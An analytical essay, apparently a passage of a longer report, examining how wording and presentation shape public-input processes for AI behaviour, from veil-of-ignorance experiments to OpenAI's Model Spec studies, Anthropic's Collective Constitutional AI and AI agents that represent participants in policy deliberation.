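In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants in Britain played a game in which each member of a group of four harvested trees from a separate field. Their bonus grew with their harvest, but some fields had many more trees than others. The assistant could either "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping players in the richer fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.

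Some participants chose the rule behind the veil, before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to help the disadvantaged. In the two largest, with about 890 participants each, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen to help the disadvantaged, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72 per cent of people behind the veil did so.

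Participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more than caution. In one study, whether people mentioned fairness, equality or equity accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for their attitude to risk. However, they gave these explanations after choosing, and fairness is an easy reason to give for helping the disadvantaged. People behind the veil also favoured the rule that helped the disadvantaged when they knew that the other players were computer bots, which cannot benefit from fairness, so some may have been protecting themselves in case they were given a poor field.

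After the game, the researchers assigned everyone a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In one of the large studies, some people who had chosen the rule that helped the disadvantaged now stood to gain from the other rule. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to endorse choices made behind the veil on reflection.

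But these two groups differed. Everyone in this comparison had started in a poor field, so many of those who knew their field had probably chosen the rule because it benefited them, and they followed their interest again when it changed. The veil also made little difference to people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose from that rule. Only 29 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 33 per cent of those who had not.

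The study most relevant to presentation replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the bar charts of the results. People behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than others, but they were no longer significantly more likely to help the disadvantaged. This suggests that the veil's effect depended partly on how the rules were described. However, with 235 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and a firm conclusion would require randomly assigning people to versions with and without the descriptions.

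The wording was also uneven. The first rule's description identified the players who would benefit as disadvantaged, while the second's left out that the help would go to players who already had the most. "Collect trees in the richest fields" would have described the second rule roughly accurately, but would probably have been less attractive.

### The greater total or the worst off

The two research programmes point to different principles. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman interpret their results as support for consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best overall outcome. In Weidinger and colleagues' studies, most people behind the veil helped those who had least. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because caution plays a very different role in the two sets of tasks.

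In the footbridge case, each person either lives or dies. The worst outcome is death under either option, so comparing only the worst outcomes does not favour either one. Anyone who wants to live should prefer a five-in-six chance of living to a one-in-six chance, however cautious they are.

Harvests come in different sizes, so caution can change the choice. Suppose that four players would collect 10, 20, 40 and 60 trees without help. The assistant can add 20 trees to each of the two best fields or 10 to each of the two worst:

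| Assistant's rule | Harvests | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as many trees as possible | 10, 20, 60, 80 | 42.5 | 10 |
| Help the most disadvantaged | 20, 30, 40, 60 | 37.5 | 20 |

Players who care only about their expected harvest should choose the rule with the higher average. The Atkinson formula can describe more cautious players if ε stands for their dislike of risk instead of inequality. In this example, the rules are equally good when ε is about 0.6. Anyone more cautious than that should help the disadvantaged, even if they care only about themselves. The largest possible harvest bonus in the real game was also only £1.50, so choosing fairness over the largest expected bonus cost people very little.

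The experiments also differed in what they compared the veil with. The players who knew their field had money at stake, so the veil removed a reason to favour themselves. People judging the footbridge dilemma were outsiders who had no position in it for the veil to hide, and the exercise made them consider their own survival.

The ventilator studies cannot distinguish between the two principles, because concern for the total benefit and concern for the worst off can both favour saving the young. Saving a younger patient will usually add more years of life, and a person who dies young has had less life than someone who dies old.

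### Is the veil a frame?

The veil of ignorance most clearly removes the bias of self-interest, which is not a presentation effect. The word "disadvantaged" can still influence a person who doesn't know which group they will join, and so can describing outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved.

The veil also asks people to imagine themselves in each position, which turns a question about inequality between others into one about risk to themselves. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that Rawls's conclusion depends on his assumption that people will play safe. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, Rawls's veil hid people's psychological dispositions as well as their social position, whereas participants in these experiments know how cautious they are. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about intensive care for newborn babies, notes that philosophers disagree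 about which health policies people would choose behind the veil.

The York question shows how the veil could favour one moral view over another. In the sixth pair, programme B differs from A only in giving the rich less. Someone who might belong to either group and wants a long life has no reason to choose B. The veil would therefore discourage levelling down both among people who had misunderstood the question and among people who value equality for its own sake.

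Researchers could test whether the veil reduces presentation effects by varying the wording for participants with and without it. In the harvesting game, for example, they could tell half of each group that the maximising rule collects as many trees as possible and the other half that it collects trees in the richest fields. If the second description reduced support for the rule equally in both groups, the veil would have removed self-interest without changing the effect of the wording.

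## How have AI companies put value questions to the public?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have each run a public input process, in which they asked roughly 1,000 people how AI should behave and turned the answers into proposed rules for a model. People's answers could have depended on the examples they saw, the wording of the options and the form of answer they could give. The companies could have measured this by giving different people different versions of the same question, but neither reported doing so.

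### Ranking four replies

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update in February 2025. By then OpenAI had begun pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed examples of model behaviour along with proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study in which people judged examples without reading the Spec. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts (messages a user might send to a chatbot) and ranked four possible replies to each.

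OpenAI created prompts on subjects about which people might reasonably disagree. Language models wrote four replies to each prompt. Three represented different realistic opinions about the best way to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Someone who wanted a fifth kind of reply could describe it in a written explanation but could not rank it. As in the surveys about driverless cars, the most popular answer may have depended on which options the designers included.

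### What 80 per cent agreement means

Participants had not read the Spec, so to compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the Spec to a model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

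The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI points out that some of its guidelines are vague enough to support several rankings, and that another model might interpret them differently. The Ranker had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would have helped to separate these explanations, but OpenAI did not report such a test. If agreement had stayed near 80 per cent, the Spec would have explained little of it.

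The figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. A random ranking of four replies would, on average, put three of the six pairs in the same order as a participant's ranking. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, chance alone would therefore produce 50 per cent agreement. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other.

An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If three-quarters of people agreed with the Ranker 90 per cent of the time and the rest agreed 50 per cent of the time, the average would still be 80 per cent, even though the Ranker would match the views of a quarter of the public no better than chance.

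### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the cases where participants disagreed with the Ranker and suggested changes. The Ranker then ranked the replies again under each changed version, and OpenAI selected changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings.

In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A model then classified people's written explanations as supporting each change, opposing it or not addressing it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

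Both methods infer a general rule from particular cases, and several rules can fit the same rankings. People who prefer a persuasive essay about taxes to a refusal may want the model to write any political content, only content about taxes, or only content that isn't aimed at a particular reader. The simplest check would be to show them the proposed rule and ask whether it is what they meant, which OpenAI acknowledges it did not do.

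OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. According to a summary on the website LLMBase, OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content on any subject for "an unspecified or broad audience". It rejected participants' wish for more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported.

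In the political case, the interests of users who want a tailored message conflict with those of the wider public, whom such messages might manipulate. But participants saw one conversation at a time, which could not show them what would happen if a model wrote millions of these messages. OpenAI notes that people judged each behaviour in isolation, for example by considering erotica without considering children's safety. Staff therefore made the trade-off, using information the participants did not have. The staff may have been right to reject the proposal, but the rankings do not show what the public would have chosen with the same information.

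### Rating criteria from −10 to 10

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analysed a second task from the same study. After ranking the replies to a prompt, people rated six criteria that a reply could meet, each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the model should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. People could also write and rate their own criteria.

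One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. People supported criteria such as citing evidence from real trials and presenting arguments on both sides, and they gave negative ratings to others, such as hinting that poorer people are lazy.

These ratings show reasons that a ranking leaves out. They also show how strongly people feel, although one person's 8 may mean the same as another's 5. But people did not have to make trade-offs. They could give both a thorough answer and a brief one a 10, and the ratings would not show which they wanted when the model could not provide both.

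Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion was rated only by its author. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, or 15.4 per prompt. Since six per prompt were supplied in advance, at least nine of the 15 typically had a single rating. People probably write down criteria they care about, so they are likely to have rated them more enthusiastically than a wider group would have.

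Hitzig and colleagues gave more weight to criteria that more people had rated. When a reply meets a criterion in the full set, it earns

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

before a final adjustment for the highest possible score. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it also contributes 10. A single participant's idea can thus count as much as one that 16 people moderately support. This protects unusual concerns from disappearing, but it also makes the score sensitive to whoever happened to write something down.

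A shorter version of the data keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt. To produce it, the researchers first rewrote every criterion in a positive form. For example, the criterion about hinting that poorer people are lazy became an instruction not to imply it. They then used language models and human review to remove repetition and conflict.

The two forms are logically equivalent, but people may not rate them equally strongly, as with Gamliel and Peer's rules for allocating treatment. To test this, researchers could ask half the participants to rate "takes a side" and half to rate "does not take a side". If wording made no difference, the average ratings would be equal and opposite, such as −6 and 6. Hitzig and colleagues did not report such a test, though they warn that the six supplied criteria may have anchored people's answers.

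A follow-up study tested whether the criteria could predict preferences between new replies. In it, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked three replies to each of up to 20 prompts. They preferred the reply with the higher score in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75 per cent of pairs. These results are evidence that the criteria capture something real about what people like, but they don't show whether different wording would have produced the same criteria.

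### Voting on one statement at a time

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic experiment, begun in 2023, in which 1,002 American adults helped to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. A model uses the principles to compare possible responses, and further training favours the responses that fit them better. The participants were representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

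People used Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements. They could choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" for each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers started the process with 21 seed statements, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, people had often been confused and proposed rules on irrelevant subjects. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have changed the final result much, because there were 275 statements after moderation and mainly the first voters would have seen the seeds.

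That is a good reason to doubt that the seeds dominated the voting. But they could still have influenced what people wrote. The seeds were examples of suitable statements, and most described a general quality of the AI rather than a choice between two outcomes. Early participants may have copied this form, and later participants may have copied them. To test this, the researchers would have needed to run the process again with different seeds.

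Moderation had a more visible effect, leaving only about a quarter as many statements as people had submitted. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too unclear to understand. Where possible, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. They also removed proposals that a change to the constitution could not achieve, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. That made sense for training this model, but it also excluded an opinion about what AI should do from the final list.

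### Which statements became principles

Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The score was designed to favour statements that both groups supported. Because it counts only "agree" votes, someone who passed on a statement lowered its score as much as someone who disagreed. The cut-off was about 0.723. The following invented results, with 65 per cent of people in group A, show how demanding this was:

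| Group A who agree | Group B who agree | Everybody who agrees | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.765 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 86% or 87% | 0.720 | No |
| 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.588 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The table shows that a statement could fail even with 86 per cent support, so a majority was not enough. The criticism is still reasonable, because a small minority could block some principles but could not get one adopted that most people opposed, however much it mattered to them.

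Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare. They did not base it on a theory of how much agreement a principle needs, and a company document with more or fewer ideas would have led to a different cut-off.

The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. Participants had voted on "AI should be respectful", but not on the instruction it became, "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original could mean that any respectful response is good enough, while the instruction favours the most respectful one, even if another is more useful.

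### Agreement that hides conflict

People voted on each statement separately, so they never had to choose between principles. One seed statement was that the AI should protect free speech, even when faced with offensive content, and another was that it should not say racist or sexist things. A person could agree with both without saying what the AI should do when a user asks for a racist joke.

More votes would not show which of two principles people would give up when the two conflict. If 85 per cent of people agree with one principle and 85 per cent agree with the other, at least 70 per cent agree with both, and their votes don't rank the two. The votes of NICE's Citizens Council didn't answer this question either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model and that resolving them would need much more human input.

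This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that people largely agree about how AI should behave. Consensus on individual statements was high, with a gap of 75 percentage points between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed on the median statement. But broad statements are easy to agree with when they mention no downside. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and the researchers did not report showing anyone a reversed version of a statement.

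The votes changed the model. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a model without harming its abilities, but the study had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the principles as participants intended.

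### Writing an answer from scratch

Open-ended questions let people answer without being given a list of options. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote two to five sentences telling an AI system how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted their answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49 per cent of answers. No other value appeared in as many as a quarter, and only 12 per cent mentioned equality or social justice.

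In the Polis vote, by contrast, the average score was 0.64, which is what a statement would receive if 80 per cent of each group agreed with it. The populations and questions differed, but the format probably explains much of the gap, because agreeing with a principle on a screen is easier than thinking of it unprompted. The 88 per cent who did not mention equality may still care about it, or may have assumed that the AI would treat people equally. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the written answers "top of mind" preferences. The answers averaged about 40 words, and people took a median of 13 minutes to complete the whole survey.

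The answers also show disagreements that a vote on a single word would hide. Among people who asked for truth, some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular or politically incorrect views. Almost all of them could agree that "the AI should be truthful" and still object to how a company applied it.

People openly disagreed about safety restrictions. About 11 per cent mentioned them, and of these, 65 per cent wanted them, 23 per cent rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings.

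The wording of even an open question influences the answers. PRISM's question gave professional help and storytelling as examples of situations where an AI might behave differently, and people who asked for adaptable behaviour often mentioned the same two. Researchers must also interpret the answers. Two of them independently sorted a tenth of the PRISM answers and agreed only moderately, so the percentages depend partly on who did the sorting.

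### A value's name or an example of it

Answers can also depend on whether a survey names a value or describes a situation that involves it. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, noticed this while designing a survey of Sri Lankan values in Sinhala, Tamil and English. When they asked directly how important "political freedom" was, many people chose options such as "not very important". People supported political freedom more strongly when a question described a situation that involved it. The researchers suggest that people were unfamiliar with the term rather than opposed to the value.

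This pilot observation is useful, but it is weak evidence because the researchers did not report how many people gave each answer or whether they assigned the questions at random. The situation may also have given people a reason to care about political freedom that the name alone did not.

The full survey of 205 respondents gives further reason to be careful with the names of values. Politeness received 95.5 per cent support, while peace received 31.6 per cent and opposition to corruption 7.9 per cent. It is hard to believe that so few people object to corruption. Muthugala and colleagues warn that the low scores may reflect how they measured these values rather than how important people think the values are.

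Political freedom scored 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed to count as a value the majority endorsed. When several questions measured one value, the researchers averaged the results, so a different mix of names and situations could have moved a value above or below 50 per cent.

OpenAI's examples and Anthropic's statements differ in a similar way. Examples show more clearly what a rule would mean in practice, but people may react to an irrelevant detail, such as a reply's length or tone. General statements avoid those details, but each person has to imagine their own example. Neither company reported asking the same people about both, which would have shown where people approved of a principle but not of its results.

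### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment as one way the company is investing in public feedback. It also says that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one reason for changes, along with internal problems, new policies and new products.

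In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It described the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The 80 per cent agreement from 2025 may not apply to the new text, because the Ranker used an earlier version. OpenAI has published the participants' data, so researchers could repeat the comparison with the new text. Asking people whether they approve of the five values would be a poorer test, because hardly anybody opposes honesty or care, and the difficult decisions arise when the values conflict.

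In 2026, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find only one attempt to make Anthropic's constitutional method more participatory, the experiment with American participants.

### What a real trade-off would look like

No report on these processes describes asking people to accept a loss for one group in return for a gain for another. OpenAI's rankings came closest to a real choice, because putting one reply first meant putting another lower, but the replies were all to a single user. In the ratings of criteria, the Polis votes and the PRISM answers, people indicated what they approved of or wanted. One of Anthropic's seed statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but it did not specify who would receive less as a result, or how much less.

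A company could ask a question more like the York one. Suppose a model has 900,000 users who write in English and 100,000 who write in Sinhala, and each asks one question:

| | Wrong answers in English | Wrong answers in Sinhala | Total wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 30,000 |
| Model B | 4% | 6% | 42,000 |

Model B narrows the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 2 but gives 12,000 more wrong answers. People who choose it accept a definite loss for the sake of equality, which they don't have to do to agree that "AI should be fair." The company could then test whether presentation affects the choice by showing half the participants the percentage of right answers instead of wrong ones, or by putting the total first. If the two halves chose differently, the company would know that its result depended on the display.

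The table compares the processes as their organisers reported them. The last two rows are academic studies, included for comparison.

| Process | What people saw | How they answered | Who wrote the options | Was presentation varied? | Trade-off between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, rankings: about 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four replies to a made-up prompt | Ranked the replies and explained why | Language models | No test reported | No, a choice between replies to one user |
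| Hitzig and colleagues, criteria: the same study | Six criteria for a good or bad reply | Rated each from −10 to 10 and could add more | OpenAI supplied six, participants wrote the rest | No test reported | No, separate ratings |
| Huang and colleagues, Polis: 1,002 Americans | Short statements, one at a time | Agreed, disagreed or passed, and could add more | Researchers wrote 21, participants wrote the rest, moderators edited | Pilots had no seed statements, but no comparison of results reported | No, approval of principles |
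| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, PRISM: 1,500 people in 75 countries | One open question | Wrote two to five sentences | Nobody, though the question gave examples | No test reported | No, a description of what they wanted |
| Muthugala and colleagues, Sri Lanka: 205 people | Names of values and descriptions of situations | Answered survey questions | Researchers, drawing on existing surveys and suggestions from language models | Names and situations differed in a pilot, but no randomised test reported | None reported |

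## What changes when an AI system interviews or represents the participants?

In most of the surveys so far, researchers wrote the questions in advance, so everyone assigned to a version read the same words. An AI interviewer chooses each follow-up question after reading the previous answer, so no two people have quite the same interview. AI systems can also summarise what participants said, draft the statements they vote on, or argue on their behalf in a discussion they don't attend. Any of these steps can change the result, and participants may never see the step that changed it.

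### Interviews that move the answers

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to different versions of a survey about tariffs and legal status for undocumented immigrants. Some people answered only a multiple-choice question on each issue, and some also had to explain their answer in writing. Others talked to a chatbot before or after the multiple-choice question, and the chatbot could ask up to three follow-up questions.

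On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the chatbot first were 0.35 points more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay (plausible range 0.13 to 0.57). Their answers about tariffs did not shift. The conversation may not be the only cause, because only this group was then asked to summarise their thoughts "now that you have discussed this and thought it through".

Later in the survey, people answered the multiple-choice questions again. Those who had talked to the chatbot after their first answer were more likely to change it than those who had only answered the questions, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Both groups answered twice, so random switching cannot explain the difference. Writing an explanation had a smaller effect, of 6 and 3 points. Answers also became very slightly more extreme after the chatbot conversation, but on immigration writing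 an explanation had almost the same effect, so giving reasons may matter more than who asks for them.

People wrote more than twice as many words to the chatbot as they did in the written explanation, and gave more reasons. But the reasons depended partly on the order of the survey. Tariff supporters were more likely to mention domestic production when the chatbot came second, and jobs when it came first.

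The chatbot also broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. Only a little over 60 per cent of people then answered both. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that people rated an AI interviewer well in both text and voice, but answered in a different style in each.

Researchers can limit this variation by asking everyone some of the same questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one group of participants answered four fixed follow-up questions as well as the ones an AI interviewer chose for them. This helps separate the effect of tailoring questions from the effect of asking more of them.

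### What a summary leaves out

Austin and colleagues asked a language model to summarise why people supported legal status for immigrants and to rate how common each reason was. In one summary, the model rated concern for families and humanitarian concerns as highly common and the lack of a criminal record as moderately common. When it labelled the answers one by one, it found the family and humanitarian reason in only 13.5 per cent of them and the lack of a criminal record in 48.6 per cent. A check of 300 labels found few clear errors, so when condensing interview answers, labelling each one and counting the reasons seems much safer than asking a model to estimate how common they are.

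Summaries can also give less space to unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' views on tariffs and asked whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Summaries by 18 language models represented those who said it did less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an open question about how AI was changing people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. The order in which the models received the opinions made no meaningful difference. The scores came from a separate model trained to imitate human raters, but that model agreed with them only moderately.

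*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between leaving speakers out and misstating their positions. Participants can notice both errors in a summary of their own interview. In a summary of a thousand interviews, they can check their own view but cannot tell whose views are missing.

A summary can also influence people who read it before they answer. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four public issues. People who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in both their attitudes and their policy support. Attitudes, but not policy support, moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. A public body that replaces its briefing with an AI summary therefore still has to decide what to emphasise and where the summary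 appears.

### Drafting statements that people will endorse

The best-known system for drafting a group's views is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to choose one. Participants then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences between statements instead of asking for them.

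The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators, and that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. Groups' views also moved closer together, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026).

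These results show that people liked the statements, but the system searches for wording that most of the group will endorse, and people can endorse a vague statement when they would reject a more precise commitment. The groups may have moved together because they discovered a shared position, or because they all read the same well-written text. The system's objective also does not require people to believe the statements they endorse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it.

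*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested the tension between agreement and precision on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. It compared ten ways of producing a group statement on each of ten topics, and two other language models judged the results. The platform's usual method, in which agents write and rank statements, scored highest for representing the agents' positions. But the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on its statements, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for a model told to be specific.

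The judges disagreed about how much representation the specific statements lost. One judge found that agents' positions favoured the usual method's statements over a standard statement 62 per cent of the time, but favoured the specific statements over it only 26 per cent of the time. The other judge's figures were 93 and 87 per cent. The evidence that being specific reduces agreement is therefore weaker than the evidence that imprecise statements can win agreement.

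### AI representatives with a budget to divide

Users of the Habermas Machine still have to write opinions and respond to drafts. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then takes their place in the discussion (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). Five agents each send one message per round. After every round, another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy.

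The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. Language models played the people the agents represented, using invented life stories. Every discussion ended as early as the procedure allowed, because the agents already agreed. The simulated people rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for how well it represented their perspective. They gave 3.97 to a policy from a group in which they had no representative, which suggests that almost any sensible list of rules would have satisfied them. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action.

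Anthis and colleagues then asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities on each of six topics, so more money for one priority meant less for another. On AI in education, for example, the priorities were giving all students access to AI tools, restricting AI so that students learn independently, protecting students from harm, and teaching them how AI works. The agents now disagreed, much as the York question reveals disagreements that general approval of equality can hide.

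To measure how closely a group's budget matched what a person wanted, the researchers calculated

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets)

An invented example shows how this works:

| Priority | Person's budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to AI tools | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Learning without AI | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Protection from harm | 30% | 35% | 5 |
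| Lessons about AI | 20% | 25% | 5 |

The differences add up to 30. This counts every percentage point that would have to move twice, once at the priority that loses it and once at the priority that gains it, so the sum is halved. The budgets would therefore match if 15 per cent of the money moved, and their similarity is 100 − 15 = 85.

### What gave an agent more influence

The main simulation covered 5,947 discussions. The researchers randomly varied the instructions each simulated person gave their agent, the speaking order and the language model behind each agent. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated the person's preferred percentages or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. The other three models did not differ significantly from one another. Telling agents to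 argue more analytically made no significant difference to their influence.

A second simulation of 6,000 discussions used only Google's Gemini models and produced the same pattern. Its effect sizes for message length, cooperation and analytical argument are the reported average slopes applied to the whole range of instructions.

| Change to the agent | Change in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Told to write 100 words per message, not 5 | +3.4 |
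| Told to cooperate very little, not very much | +3.1 |
| States the person's percentages | +2.5 |
| Asks for more than the person wants | +2.1 |
| Speaks fifth in each round, not first | +1.8 |
| Uses the most influential Gemini model, not the least | +1.3 |
| Told to argue very analytically, not very little | −0.1 (not significant) |

Budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 when an agent represented the person, compared with 68.8 for budgets from other groups on the same topic, where the person had no representative. Having an agent therefore added only 6.2 points on average, and the gap between the wordiest and tersest agents was more than half that size.

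In this experiment, the researchers assigned message length and speaking order at random, so neither depended on how much the simulated person knew or cared. When length isn't random, someone with a lot to say may deserve a longer hearing. Longer messages can also contain more reasons. An agent that speaks last can respond to everyone else, and its message is the last one before the Policy Writer revises the budget.

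The advantage of stating numbers is easier to defend. The interviewer had instructions not to ask for percentages, so the other agents had to describe their person's wishes in words. Part of the advantage probably came from giving the Policy Writer more exact information. Asking everyone for percentages would remove this difference between participants.

Other parts of the design may have affected every budget. The Policy Writer had instructions to usually move at least one priority by ten points or more in each revision, unless the group clearly favoured the current draft. The agents could also change the position they argued for if someone refuted their person's reasons. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) explains the distinction in political theory between a delegate, who does what the people they represent would do, and a trustee, who follows their own judgment about what is best. An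 agent that can abandon its person's position has some of a trustee's freedom, and two agents with different instructions about changing position could produce different budgets from the same interview.

The descriptions of the priorities may also cause presentation effects. One option on biological research promised freedom from "tight restrictions and red tape", and another on the economy would protect human jobs "even if the humans are worse than AI". Anthis and colleagues chose the wording partly so that the simulated people would spread their money fairly evenly across the four priorities. This helps create disagreement, but it means that an even split is partly due to the wording. They did not test other descriptions.

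### The experiment with people

Anthis and colleagues also recruited Americans to take part in three processes, in random order and on a different topic each time. They excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, leaving 746 for analysis. In "direct discussion", the person joined four AI agents that played members of the public and other representatives. In another process, an agent interviewed the person and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

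| Process | Average satisfaction (1–10) | Average change in the person's own budget |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion with AI agents | 7.6 | 15.4 points |
| Represented by an AI agent | 6.9 | 13.9 points |
| Single AI system | 6.1 | Not given |

"Direct discussion" did not involve other people, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI representative is better or worse than a meeting of citizens. When the researchers asked participants to compare being represented by an AI with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but none of them had taken part in a human discussion during the experiment.

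The paper reports that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI system and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire results collected after each process. On the final ratings in the table, agents closed a little over half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

The wording of the questions may have influenced the final ratings. The question about direct discussion reminded people that they had worked on a policy "based on your views". The question about the single AI system described it as having reasoned "without any additional input", although the system had interviewed them first. The three processes ranked in the same order in shorter check-ins along the way, which asked only whether people liked the process so far. But agents' advantage over the single system was only 0.08 standard deviations in the check-ins, compared with 0.33 in the final ratings.

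Participants also judged the process with agents significantly fairer than the single system and about as fair as direct discussion. These judgments matter for whether people accept the result, but they don't show that it is free of presentation effects. Each person saw only one discussion on a topic, with one speaking order and one description of each priority, so they couldn't tell whether their agent would have won more money for their priorities by speaking last.

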